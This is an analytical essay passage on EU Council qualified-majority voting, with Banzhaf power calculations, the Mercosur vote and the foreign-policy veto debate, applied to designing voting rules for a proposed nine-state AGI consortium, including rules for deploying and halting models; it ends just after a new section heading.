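The Council of the EU has used the double majority, which Poland tried to stop, since November 2014. Because the rule counts states and people directly, governments no longer have to negotiate how many votes each gets. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation this way, according to its online guide *Qualified majority*.

### Two tests

Article 16(4) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires a yes vote from at least 55% of the Council's members, currently 15 of 27, whose countries have at least 65% of the Union's population. Any 13 states can block a proposal, even the 13 smallest, which together have less than 10% of the population. States with more than 35% of the population can also block it if there are at least four of them.

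These thresholds apply when the proposal comes from the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the EU's High Representative for foreign policy. For other proposals, Article 238 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) raises the first threshold to 72% of the states, or 20 of 27. Any eight states can then block a proposal, and the eight smallest have 3.2% of the EU's population. Governments may trust the Commission more because it drafts proposals for the whole Union. An AGI consortium could likewise set a lower quota for proposals from its own technical staff than for those from a member.

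Some decisions still need unanimity. The Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* lists foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the long-term budget, the harmonisation of indirect taxes, new rights for EU citizens, and some measures on justice, home affairs and social protection.

| Type of decision | Support needed | Fewest states that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 14 states | 14 |
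| Proposal from the Commission or High Representative | 15 states with 65% of the population | 4 |
| Other proposals under a qualified majority | 20 states with 65% of the population | 3 |
| Foreign policy and other sensitive matters | No votes against | 1 |

An abstention counts as a vote against in a qualified majority vote, because both thresholds are shares of the whole membership. Under unanimity, a decision can pass even if some members abstain. A government that dislikes a foreign policy decision can therefore abstain and let it pass without endorsing it, but on an ordinary law it may have to vote yes to avoid helping the opponents.

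### The four-member clause

The Council of the EU updates its population figures every January. For 2026, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives Germany 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%, or 46.84% together. If only these three voted no, the yes side would have just 53% of the population, short of the required 65%. The proposal would pass anyway, because under the treaty, fewer than four members cannot block a proposal. They could block it if any fourth state joined them, even Malta, which has 0.13% of the population.

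The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that the clause prevents a very small number of the most populous states from blocking a decision. Intelsat's all-but-three rule did the same in the satellite consortium. The treaty does not repeat the clause for the 72% rule, so its wording would let Germany, France and Italy block a proposal under that rule by themselves.

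The clause can change very few results. No two states together have more than 35% of the population (Germany and France come closest, with 33.65%), so it matters only when exactly three states oppose a proposal and together exceed that share. With the 2026 figures, there are 20 such groups of three, out of more than 134 million ways 27 states can divide. Kirsch and Langner leave the clause out of their calculations because it does not appreciably affect the Banzhaf index. But three large neighbours with similar economies are much more likely to be the only states opposing a proposal than three states picked at random. Germany belongs to 18 of the 20 groups, so the clause reduces its blocking power the most.

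Article 238 has a more flexible version for votes in which only some members take part, such as votes on the euro. A blocking minority must then contain at least the smallest number of states that could together exceed 35% of the participating population, plus one more. Germany and France have about 42% of the population of the euro countries, so the minimum is three. The formula would give four for the whole Union, the same as the fixed clause. It would suit a small consortium better than a fixed number, because a member with more than 35% of the weight would need only one ally to block, instead of the three it would need under a four-member clause.

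### What changed from Nice to Lisbon

Under the Council's previous rules, set by the Treaty of Nice, each state had a negotiated number of votes. Germany, France, Britain and Italy had 29 each, Spain and Poland had 27 each, and the rest had between 3 and 14. A proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes and a majority of the states, or two thirds of the states if it did not come from the Commission. Any government could also ask for a check that the states voting yes had 62% of the population, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

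Germany had more than twice as many people as Poland but only two more votes. Its size mattered mainly in the population check. In the 2008 figures that Kirsch and Langner use, Germany and any two of France, Britain and Italy had more than 38% of the population. Their 87 votes were four short of a blocking minority, but they could still block a proposal by asking for the check. France, Britain and Italy together had only 37.1%, so they could not. Germany later lost this option under the four-member clause, but it gained much more from the new population test.

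The table gives Kirsch and Langner's normalised Banzhaf indices for both treaties, with Britain still a member.

| State | Nice | Lisbon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.78% | 11.54% | +48% |
| France | 7.78% | 9.07% | +16% |
| Italy | 7.78% | 8.54% | +10% |
| Spain | 7.42% | 6.69% | −10% |
| Poland | 7.42% | 5.61% | −24% |
| Netherlands | 3.97% | 3.50% | −12% |
| Hungary | 3.68% | 2.73% | −26% |
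| Denmark | 2.18% | 2.19% | 0% |
| Latvia | 1.25% | 1.80% | +44% |
| Malta | 0.94% | 1.58% | +68% |

The largest states gained because their whole population now counts. The smallest gained because each is one of 27 in the test that counts states, while Malta had less than 1% of the votes under Nice. States in between lost share because they had negotiated well at Nice and are neither large enough nor small enough to gain from either test. Słomczyński and Życzkowski note that Spain and Poland were the main opponents of the change, which fits these figures. Hungary lost a slightly larger fraction of its power than Poland did, but Poland had more power under Nice.

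The loss is smaller than it looks because the shares are of a total that grew. Only 2.0% of possible coalitions could pass a proposal under Nice, compared with 12.8% under Lisbon. Even if Poland had been decisive in every coalition that could pass a proposal under Nice, it would have been decisive in at most 4.1% of the coalitions that included it.

A lower limit for Lisbon follows from the way Słomczyński and Życzkowski count. A state's decisive positions equal the number of passing coalitions that include it minus the number that do not. If one adds this up for all 27 states, each passing coalition contributes its yes votes minus its no votes, which is at least 15 − 12 = 3. Poland has 5.6% of the total, so its chance of being decisive is at least

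$$0.056 \times 3 \times 2 \times 12.8\% \approx 4.3\%$$

The factor of 2 appears because half of all coalitions include Poland. Poland thus has a smaller share of the power than before, but its vote changes the result more often. A government that mainly wants to block proposals might still prefer the Nice rules, under which hardly anything would pass if states voted at random.

### Why the harder test matters more

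If proposals that pass one test almost always pass the other, the second test rarely changes the outcome, and the weights in the first are the ones that matter. This happened under the Treaty of Nice, where, according to Kirsch and Langner, a coalition with 255 votes nearly always included a majority of the states and at least 62% of the population.

Under Lisbon, both tests matter, but the population test blocks more proposals than the count of states. If each state voted by coin toss, at least 15 of the 27 would vote yes 35% of the time. The states voting yes would hold at least 65% of the population only about 16% of the time, as estimated from a bell curve and the 2008 population figures. Proposals would pass both tests 12.8% of the time. The population test therefore stops nearly two thirds of the proposals that have enough states, while the count of states stops only about a fifth of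 those that have enough population. As a result, large states gain more from the rule than small ones. Malta gets practically all of its voting power of 1.58% from cases that the count of states decides.

A small change in the quotas could reverse this. *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026) mentions a Franco-German proposal to set both thresholds at 60%, which would require 17 states.

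| Thresholds (states and population) | Chance of enough states | Chance of enough population |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 65% | 35% | About 16% |
| 60% and 60% | 12% | About 26% |

The count of states would then be the harder test, and small states would gain power at the expense of large ones, even though the population weights would stay the same. Under the proposal, 11 small states could block a law by number, two fewer than now, while opponents blocking on population would need to represent more than 40% of the EU's population.

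### Italy and the Mercosur vote

On 9 January 2026 the Council approved a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. The EU had split the deal into two texts, as RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote* explains. One is a broad partnership agreement, which all 27 member states must ratify. The other is an interim agreement that covers just the trade part of the deal. It needed only a qualified majority of governments and later the European Parliament's consent, because trade is a matter for the EU alone. Without the split, any one country could have stopped the whole deal.

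Before the vote, CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy* listed France, Poland, Ireland, Austria, Hungary and Italy as intending to vote against, and Belgium as likely to abstain for technical reasons. Of these countries, only Italy did not vote as predicted.

| Country | Position | Share of population | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Against | 15.18% | 15.18% |
| Poland | Against | 8.29% | 23.47% |
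| Hungary | Against | 2.11% | 25.58% |
| Austria | Against | 2.03% | 27.61% |
| Ireland | Against | 1.20% | 28.81% |
| Belgium | Abstained | 2.63% | 31.44% |
| Italy | In favour | 13.19% | 44.63% if it had opposed |

The opponents needed more than 35% of the population to block the deal. They already had more than four states, but even with Belgium's abstention counted on their side, they were about 3.6 percentage points short on population. Italy would have put them well over. Of the 21 states that supported the deal, the 20 other than Italy would have been enough by number, but they have only 55.4% of the population.

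During the ambassadors' first vote, on extra safeguards for farmers, Italy and others indicated that they would support the whole deal. Italy decided the result because it was the large country that had not settled its position, but Germany, Spain, Romania or the Netherlands could each have completed the blocking minority instead. According to RTÉ, suggestions that France had lobbied Romania to vote no appeared to be unfounded, and Romania's ambassador confirmed that the country supported the deal. If Belgium had voted yes, adding Romania would have brought the opponents' total to only 33%, which was not enough to block the deal.

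The same positions would have produced different results under other rules. The next table uses the Nice votes of today's 27 members, including the seven that Croatia received when it joined, and keeps the old quota of 73.9%. The last row uses square-root votes with the Jagiellonian quota.

| Rule | Share needed | Yes side with Italy | Yes side without Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double majority, population test | 65% | 68.6% | 55.4% |
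| Nice votes | 73.9% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Square-root votes | 61.6% | 71.3% | 62.9% |

Of the three rules, only the double majority made Italy's vote decisive. The deal would have failed under the Nice votes even with Italy's support, and passed under square-root votes even if Italy had opposed it. This comparison assumes that every government would have acted the same way under each rule, which is unlikely, since the Commission would have tried to persuade whichever countries it needed.

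The opponents could also have asked for more time. The clause on delays that Poland obtained in 2007 became easier to use in April 2017, according to CVCE. Opponents now need only 55% of what a blocking minority requires, or about 19% of the population, and France and Poland together have more than that. The clause only obliges the Council to keep looking for a solution for a reasonable time, so the opponents could have used it to delay the agreement but not to defeat it.

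Poland instead asked the Court of Justice to annul the Council's decision on 10 May 2026, nine days after the EU began to apply the trade agreement provisionally. The Court's Vice-President refused to suspend the decision in the meantime, because Poland had not shown that the decision was likely to cause serious and irreparable damage (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-460/26 R*, 2026).

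### The dispute over foreign policy vetoes

Majority voting has replaced many national vetoes. The Council used it for about 30% of its decisions in the early 1990s and close to 80% by the 2010s, according to The Brussels Times' *Unlock the veto deadlock to secure Europe's enlargement*. Foreign policy is one of the main exceptions. Zsiros's *The EU wants to end the era of national vetoes* cites a list by the University College London lecturer Michal Ovádek showing that 15 member states used 46 vetoes of all kinds between 2011 and late 2025. Hungary used 19 of them and Poland seven.

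The campaign against these vetoes gained force in 2026 because Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that he had already agreed to. He blocked it over damage to a pipeline that carried Russian oil to Hungary, and gave way after losing an election in April. *Germany calls for end to EU unanimity rule to stop decision-making 'standstill'* (Fleischmann, 2026) reported that in May the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called for qualified majorities in place of unanimity and announced that twelve states had come together to bring about the change.

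In September, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden sent a joint letter to the High Representative, Kaja Kallas, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). They wanted consensus where possible, but asked governments to give valid reasons for blocking a decision, stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes, and abstain more often. They also wanted the EU to examine the treaty provisions that allow a move to qualified majority voting.

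Nuttall notes that smaller states have traditionally valued unanimity as protection against the largest ones. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not sign the letter. Each can currently block a foreign policy decision alone. Under the double majority, together they would need ten more states to block one, or allies with about a third of the EU's population. Germany and France could block one with just Finland and Luxembourg.

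Unanimity also gives every state the same share of voting power, 3.7%. Under the double majority, Germany would have three times that share and Estonia less than half, according to Kirsch and Langner's figures. Yet size does not explain which governments signed the letter. Luxembourg supports the change even though its share would fall by more than half. Poland and Italy did not sign, although their shares would rise and Italy belongs to an older group of governments called the Friends of QMV (qualified majority voting) in Foreign Policy. Governments probably care more about what they expect from particular decisions than about their average influence.

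The strongest defence of the veto is that it protects a small country from being outvoted on its vital interests. Even a low chance of that may worry the country more than any number of blocked statements. The commentary site EUalive argues in *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) that a right to abstain cannot replace a government's right to refuse. But keeping the veto also means accepting other states' vetoes, so a Baltic government has to accept that Hungary or Slovakia can block sanctions on Russia that it badly wants. Whether a small state should give up the veto therefore depends on whether it fears a common decision more than having none.

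The treaty already offers something between the two systems. A single vote against still blocks a decision, but under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, a state can instead abstain with a formal statement. It then does not have to apply the decision but accepts that the decision commits the Union. The decision fails if the states abstaining this way make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the population. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, likens this to a majority of two thirds of the states and two thirds of the population. The treaty's rule is more lenient, since the abstaining states must reach both thirds to block a decision. Germany and France together have more than a third of the population but could not block a decision by abstaining, and neither could the nine smallest states.

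Article 31 also lets ministers use a qualified majority in certain cases, such as carrying out a decision already taken or acting on a proposal that national leaders have asked the High Representative to make. Most governments have resisted using these exceptions widely. According to Duval, they fear losing their own vetoes later and worry that arguments over details would move up to the leaders' summits.

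A broader switch to qualified majority voting would use the "passerelle", or bridging clause, in Article 31(3), which can extend it to more foreign policy decisions without a new treaty. But national leaders must agree unanimously, so any government can block the change. Defence decisions would still require unanimity. The enlargement commissioner Marta Kos has suggested using the general passerelle in Article 48(7), according to Eunews (2025), but that is harder because national parliaments can also object. Founders of an AGI consortium who wanted majority decisions would do better to put them in the first treaty than to rely on members giving up vetoes later.

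The EU has sometimes avoided vetoes by choosing a different legal basis, as it did with the Mercosur deal. In 2025 it kept Russian assets frozen by switching from sanctions, which needed unanimity, to an economic emergency clause, which needs only a qualified majority. It also planned to phase out Russian gas through ordinary legislation despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia. Zsiros cites experts who think such moves risk defeat in court and could discredit the system. These cases also show that a veto protects a state only as well as the treaty defines the matters it covers. In an AGI consortium, the other members could get around a state's veto over "deployment" by approving the same release as a "test".

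The European Parliament backed more majority voting in October 2025 by 310 votes to 277, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves report calling for review of Treaties*. The European Commission (2026) also wants governments to reconsider unanimity in key areas, but neither institution can make the change. Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, reported in September that reform had made no progress and predicted that a Commission review due before the October summit would recommend more abstentions.

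Bruegel's *Europe beyond unanimity on security* (2026) argues that Orbán's defeat gave the EU a short time to use the passerelle before another government adopts his methods. Either way, Bruegel expects the EU to need a new legal basis eventually. It suggests that willing countries bypass the holdouts by signing a separate security treaty, which would make majority voting the norm for sanctions, some arms purchases and support for partners under attack. Members would contribute 0.5% of their GDP each year. They could change the treaty only by unanimity, to protect their control over their own budgets.

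## The formulas applied to a nine-state AGI consortium

Governments designed the EU's double majority for a large council in which every state has less than a fifth of the population. In the nine-founder project that MacAskill proposes, the United States would have nearly half the population and most of the equity, so the same rule can work very differently.

The United States had 342.6 million people in July 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The Statistics Bureau of Japan's monthly estimate, *人口推計* (2026), gives Japan 122.7 million in August. The Office for National Statistics' *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026) gives the United Kingdom 69.6 million. The Canadian figure comes from CTV News' *Canada's population hits 41.8M, lowest growth since 1945* (2026). The figures for the three smallest founders come from the Australian Bureau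 of Statistics' *Australia's population up 1.5% in December 2025*, Statistics Netherlands' *Population growth slowed in the first half of 2026* (2026) and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Population and migration (M12)*. The figures for Germany and South Korea are official estimates from mid-2026.

| Founder | Population (millions) | Share of population | Square root | Share of square-root votes |
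|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342.6 | 44.9% | 18.51 | 25.5% |
| Japan | 122.7 | 16.1% | 11.08 | 15.3% |
| Germany | 83.3 | 10.9% | 9.13 | 12.6% |
| United Kingdom | 69.6 | 9.1% | 8.34 | 11.5% |
| South Korea | 51.1 | 6.7% | 7.15 | 9.9% |
| Canada | 41.8 | 5.5% | 6.47 | 8.9% |
| Australia | 27.8 | 3.6% | 5.27 | 7.3% |
| Netherlands | 18.2 | 2.4% | 4.26 | 5.9% |
| New Zealand | 5.4 | 0.7% | 2.32 | 3.2% |
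| Total | 762.4 | 100% | 72.51 | 100% |

### Votes by equity

MacAskill gives the United States 52 points of equity out of 100 and the other eight founders 15 between them. If the eight split those 15 points equally, each has 1.875. The United States can pass any ordinary decision by itself, so nobody else has any voting power on those decisions.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If only the founders vote, the American share is

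$$\frac{52}{52 + 15} = \frac{52}{67} = 77.6\%$$

Under the draft treaty, which leaves out the founders' test, the United States could therefore pass major decisions alone as well. If other countries bought 11 points, its 52 points would be exactly two thirds of the total of 78, so it would lose this ability if they bought any more. If countries bought all 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of 90 points, or 57.8%, and would need 8 more to reach two thirds. Five of the founders could supply these, but so could the later members alone.

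The founders' test changes this far more than the two-thirds quota does, because the United States then needs at least five of its eight partners. There are 56 ways to choose five partners, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and one to choose all eight, so 93 coalitions can pass a proposal. The partners have too few votes to pass anything without the United States, so it is decisive in all 93.

A partner is decisive only when exactly five partners vote yes and it is one of them. The other four can come from the remaining seven partners in 35 ways. The founders' decisive positions therefore add up to

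$$93 + 8 \times 35 = 373$$

The United States could defeat 93 of the possible winning coalitions by withdrawing its vote, which gives it 24.9% of the voting power. Each of the eight partners could defeat 35, which gives it 9.4%. Without the requirement that at least six of the nine states agree, the United States would have 100% of the power for as long as only founders voted. Japan and New Zealand have equal power under this requirement, although Japan has 23 times as many people.

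Countries that bought equity later would be dummies under the same rule, meaning that their votes could never change the outcome of a major or ordinary decision. This would be true even if they owned all 23 points, a quarter of the votes. The United States and any five partners have at least 61.4 points, more than two thirds of 90, so they could pass a decision without the later members. With fewer than five partners, the United States would fail the founders' test however the later members voted.

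This result depends on an equal split of the 15 points. If the partners divided them by population, the five smallest would have only 5.2 points between them. A coalition of those five and the United States would then need another 2.8 points, so the later members' votes would sometimes matter. Under MacAskill's proposal, buyers also get a share of the profits, so equity might still be a good investment, but a government buying it for influence should first check whether its votes could change an outcome.

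### Square-root votes

The formula for the Jagiellonian quota, at which voting power roughly matches square-root votes, gives

$$q \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{762.4}}{72.51}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.381) = 69.0\%$$

The unrounded quota is 69.04%, so opponents need more than 30.96% of the votes to block a decision. The United States has 25.53%, which is 5.4 points too few to block alone, but any partner except New Zealand can make up the difference. To pass a decision, the United States needs at least four partners, because even Japan, Germany and Britain would give it only 64.9%. The eight partners have 74.5%, so they can pass a decision that the United States opposes if all of them, or all but New Zealand, vote for it.

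Eighteen groups of three partners can also block without the United States, some by tiny margins. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have 31.01% between them, and Japan's population is falling by about 0.5% a year, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan. If the quota stayed the same and no other population changed, the three would lose their ability to block within two years.

The formula is unreliable for small councils, so other quotas are worth trying. At a quota of 69.04%, Japan has the largest mismatch, with 15.3% of the votes and 16.7% of the voting power. A two-thirds quota works better because no founder's share of the power differs from its share of the votes by more than 0.7 percentage points.

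At two thirds, 105 of the 512 possible divisions pass. The United States votes yes in 101 of them. In the other four it votes no, either alone or with just Australia, the Netherlands or New Zealand. By Słomczyński and Życzkowski's method, the number of its decisive positions is therefore

$$101 - 4 = 97$$

The United States holds 25.3% of the nine founders' 383 decisive positions, so its share of the power is close to its 25.5% share of the votes. It can block a proposal with any one of Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea or Canada, or with any two of the three smallest partners.

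A quota above about 74.5% would restore the American veto, since the other eight states together could no longer reach it. But at 75% the United States would need five partners to pass anything, and Japan could block proposals with Germany, Britain or South Korea. The share of divisions that pass would fall from 21% to 10%, and the American vote would be decisive about half as often.

### The EU rule with and without its clause

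With nine founders, the EU rule requires five states (55% of nine is 4.95) that together have 65% of the population. Without the four-member clause, the United States can block a decision alone, because the other eight have only 55.1% of the population, and Japan, Germany and Britain can block one together, with 36.1%. To pass a decision, the United States needs at least four partners with a combined 20.1% of the population.

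In a council of nine, the four-member clause lets any six founders pass a decision, whatever their population. The population test therefore matters only when the founders split five to four. Five founders can then pass a decision only if they include the United States, and 59 of the 70 possible groups of five that include it meet the population test.

The clause hardly ever matters in the EU, but among the nine founders it changes the result in 38 of the 512 possible combinations of votes. In one of these, Japan, Germany and Britain are the only opponents. In the other 37, at least six partners outvote the United States. For example, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with 28% of the population, could overrule the United States, Japan and Germany, with 72%.

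With the clause, the United States needs three partners to block a proposal. It votes yes in 152 of the 189 divisions that pass and no in 37, so it has 115 decisive positions out of 563, or 20.4% of the voting power. Without the clause, it has 151 out of 429, or 35.2%.

Under the more flexible clause that the EU uses when only some members take part, the United States would need just one ally to block a decision. Compared with having no clause, this changes the result in only one of the 512 possible divisions, the one in which the United States alone opposes a decision that all eight partners support. Its share of the power would be 34.4%, only slightly less than without the clause.

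Intelsat's 1973 rules come close to the EU rule with the four-member clause. If the treaty capped the American vote at 40% and divided the rest equally, each partner would have 7.5%. The United States and four partners would then have 70%, enough for a two-thirds majority, while the all-but-three override would let any six founders pass a decision. The EU rule also lets any six states pass a decision, and lets five do so if they meet a population requirement. Governments would still see the two rules differently, because a negotiated cap stays at 40% while populations change.

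| Rule | Can the United States pass alone? | Can it block alone? | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, simple majority | Yes | Yes | The United States |
| Equity, two thirds, founders voting alone | Yes | Yes | The United States |
| Equity, two thirds, all 23 points sold to countries | No, needs 8 more points | Yes | The United States |
| Equity, two thirds, with the founders' test | No, needs five partners | Yes | The United States; any four partners |
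| Intelsat's cap and override | No, needs four partners | No, needs three partners | The United States and any three partners; any five partners |
| Square root, two thirds | No, needs at least four partners | No, needs one of the five largest partners or two others | The United States and one of the five; ten groups of three partners |
| Square root, 69.04% | No, needs at least four partners | No, needs any partner except New Zealand | The United States and that partner; 18 groups of three partners |
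| Square root, 75% | No, needs at least five partners | Yes | The United States; Japan with Germany, Britain or South Korea |
| EU rule, four-member clause | No, needs at least four partners | No, needs three partners | The United States and any three partners; Japan with three others, in 11 combinations |
| EU rule, flexible clause | No, needs at least four partners | No, needs any one partner | The United States and any partner; Japan, Germany and Britain |
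| EU rule, no clause | No, needs at least four partners | Yes | The United States; Japan, Germany and Britain |

Suppose the five English-speaking founders want to deploy a new model, while Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands want to wait. The proposal to deploy passes under the draft treaty's two-thirds rule, because the United States has enough votes by itself. It also passes under Intelsat's rules, with 70% of the votes. It falls one state short under the founders' test. It also fails under the EU rule, with or without a blocking-minority clause, because the five have 63.9% of the population and need 65%.

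Under square-root votes the five have only 56.4%, well short of two thirds. If the Netherlands joined them, the model would pass the founders' test and the EU rule, but it would still fail under square-root votes, with 62.3% in favour. The five would do better to persuade Germany or Japan, either of which would be enough without the Netherlands. A small state's vote matters most under rules that count states, so the choice of rule also determines which states the United States would have to persuade.

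### Adding India, then China

All these results depend on which states are in the consortium. If India joined the nine founders, it would have 65.2% of the total population using its official projection of about 1,429 million people, or just under 66% using Worldometer's figure of 1,477 million, which is based on United Nations data. India alone would then meet the EU's population test, although it is not a leader in AI.

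The nine founders together would have only 34.8% of the population, so they could not block a decision on population even if they all voted no. They could still block it by number, since six of the ten members would have to vote in favour. With the four-member clause, any seven states could pass a decision, or any six if India was one of them. It would not matter which founders voted with India, so the United States would have exactly as much voting power as New Zealand, despite having 64 times as many people.

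India's exact population hardly affects this. Even with 60% of the total population, India could reach 65% with any five founders, and the founders could not reach 65% without India. If the treaty dropped the clause, India would have a veto and the United States would not.

China's official population is about 1,405 million. If China joined too, India would have 39.7% of the population, China 39.1% and the United States 9.5%. Any eight of the eleven members could then pass a decision, as could any seven that included both India and China. Without the clause, India and China would each have a veto.

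The next table compares the three memberships, again treating votes as coin tosses.

| | Nine founders | With India | With India and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of the population | 44.9% | 15.6% | 9.5% |
| American share of square-root votes | 25.5% | 16.8% | 12.5% |
| Indian share of square-root votes | – | 34.3% | 25.6% |
| How often the United States is decisive, EU rule with four-member clause | 45% | 19% | 13% |
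| How often India is decisive, same rule | – | 41% | 24% |
| How often New Zealand is decisive, same rule | 18% | 19% | 13% |

Square-root votes reduce the shift but don't prevent it. With India as a tenth member, the square roots add up to 110.3, of which India has 37.8, or 34.3%. That is just enough for a veto at a two-thirds quota. The quota formula makes it even easier for India to block, because it sets the ten-member quota at 71.2%. Avoiding an Indian veto would require a quota of 65.7% or below. At two thirds, the United States would need India or at least two other partners to block, and the only pairs large enough are Japan with Germany and Japan with Britain.

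If China joined, India would lose its veto, because each would have about a quarter of the square-root votes. Together they would have 50.9%, enough to pass anything by a simple majority. Under a two-thirds threshold, the United States could block a proposal with either of them, but would need at least four of the original founders if both China and India supported the proposal.

Under MacAskill's formula, which allocates votes by equity, India would get votes only by buying equity. Even if it bought all 23 points, it would have no power on major decisions under the founders' test with equal shares. If the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing carried votes, India's share of them would be about 0.9 of a point. A formula based on population, by contrast, can give India more influence than the country that builds the AI.

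### What the founders would gain or lose

The last comparison uses the chance that a member's vote is decisive, not the member's share of the voting power. The founders' test in the second column assumes that votes are allocated by equity, as in MacAskill's plan.

| Founder | Founders' test | Square root, two thirds | EU rule, four-member clause | EU rule, no clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 38% | 45% | 59% |
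| Japan | 14% | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Germany | 14% | 18% | 25% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 18% | 23% | 15% |
| South Korea | 14% | 15% | 22% | 14% |
| Canada | 14% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Australia | 14% | 11% | 21% | 12% |
| Netherlands | 14% | 8% | 19% | 11% |
| New Zealand | 14% | 4% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of divisions that pass | 18% | 21% | 37% | 29% |

Every partner's vote is decisive most often under the EU rule with the four-member clause. The next best rule for Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea is square-root votes. Canada does equally well under square-root votes and the founders' test, and the three smallest partners do better under the founders' test. New Zealand's vote would be decisive about three times as often under the founders' test as under square-root votes. MacAskill wants the partners to bargain with the United States as a group, but they would first have to agree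 on which rule to ask for.

As in the EU, the double majority without a clause gives the largest and smallest states more power than square-root votes do, and gives middle-sized states less. The United States' share of the voting power rises from 25% under square-root votes to 35% under the double majority, and New Zealand's doubles from 3% to 6%, while Japan's falls from 16% to 11% and Britain's from 12% to 9%. Życzkowski and Słomczyński point out that Penrose partly predicted this in 1952, when he wrote that requiring both a vote by population and a vote by country would tend to favour large countries. With the four-member clause, however, the United States has a smaller share of the power than under square-root votes, because the clause removes its veto.

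On average influence alone, the United States should prefer the EU rule with the clause to the founders' test, since its vote would be decisive 45% of the time rather than 36%. It would almost certainly refuse, because six of its partners could use the EU rule to order it to hand over its most advanced model. Under square-root votes with a two-thirds quota, all eight partners together could do the same. The United States would need only one large partner to block them. It could easily find one on most decisions, but may not on this one, because every partner would stand to gain from voting against it.

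Weighting votes by equity and adding the founders' test avoids this problem. The United States keeps its veto on major decisions and full control of the rest, while four partners can stop it from deploying a model or releasing its weights. In return, according to Forethought, it would share the costs, attract researchers from other countries and get priority access to advanced chips. It might also more easily recruit American researchers who would be reluctant to work on a government project.

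The partners could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or to build their own AGI, an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill argues that such threats need not be very credible if the demands on the United States are modest. By that reasoning, the partners are more likely to win a founders' test than a rule that lets them overrule the United States.

If American leaders thought AI would be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing costs would be a large part of the consortium's appeal. If they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they would accept much larger costs to get the project right. MacAskill considers the first more likely. But leaders who expected an explosion would also have the strongest reason to keep a veto, so they might be more willing to contribute money than to give up votes.

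The EU rule without the four-member clause deserves more attention than it has had. It keeps the American veto, and the United States, Japan, Germany and Britain would all be decisive more often than under the founders' test. South Korea would be decisive equally often, and only the four smallest founders would be decisive less often. But if the rule applied to every decision, the United States would give up its control of ordinary ones, so a treaty would probably have to limit the rule to major decisions.

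Its other weakness for the United States is that it depends on who joins later. In MacAskill's draft, excluding a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision. If India applied, the nine founders would vote under the existing rule on whether to exclude it. The United States would need at least four partners with a fifth of the population to keep India out. Without them, India would join and take over the American veto. A government that understood this would insist on fixed population shares or a veto on admissions before signing.

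## Blocs, deadlocks and new members: how voting rules fail in practice

The calculations for the nine founders assume that governments vote independently, that nobody joins or leaves, and that the losers accept the result. They also don't specify what happens to the AI when a proposal fails. A treaty with a sensible formula can go wrong on any of these points.

### Deploying a model and halting one

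MacAskill's founders' test in practice requires the United States and at least five of its eight partners to agree. The treaty could require that majority to deploy a finished model, or it could let the model go into use on a set date unless the same majority voted to halt it.

| | Majority needed to deploy | Majority needed to halt |
|---|---|---|
| If the founders can't agree | The model stays unused | The model goes into use |
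| What the United States can do alone | Keep it unused | Keep it in use |
| What any four partners can do | Keep it unused | Keep it in use |
| Chance that the model is in use if founders vote by coin toss | 18% | 82% |

The members, votes and quota are the same in both columns. Each member's Banzhaf index is also the same, since it doesn't depend on what happens when a proposal fails. But a government that wanted a quick release would much prefer the second rule, because members who can block a proposal can secure the default outcome. The usual sign of a badly chosen default is delay, as the side that likes it has little reason to negotiate.

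Forethought's draft treaty lists "when to deploy a model" among the major decisions, but not when to withdraw one. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States can order it alone. The United States can also refuse it alone, whether the decision is ordinary or major. The partners could therefore delay a model's release but could not recall the model afterwards, although some dangers may appear only once people use it.

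One remedy is to approve each model for a limited time, so that it goes out of use unless the members renew the approval. But expiring approvals give every blocking minority bargaining power, as they do in the chip rules that Aarne and Petrie propose. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting this, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should perhaps have the consent of all the major parties. They think this approach would be more feasible if the members could separate the chips used for AI research from those that run existing services. A deadlock would then stop research without shutting down critical systems.

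Another option is a "ratchet", under which the first rules are very strict and later ones can only loosen them. A deadlock would leave the strict rules in place. But the members could not tighten the rules again if a risk turned out to be worse than they thought, so a ratchet suits only a consortium that starts out very cautious.

A treaty could also make it easier to pause a model than to deploy it, for example by letting any four of the nine founders suspend a model for 30 days. The rule would have to count founders rather than equity votes, because the United States holds a majority of the equity votes and its partners could not reach even a simple majority without it.

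### Proposals that stand unless a majority rejects them

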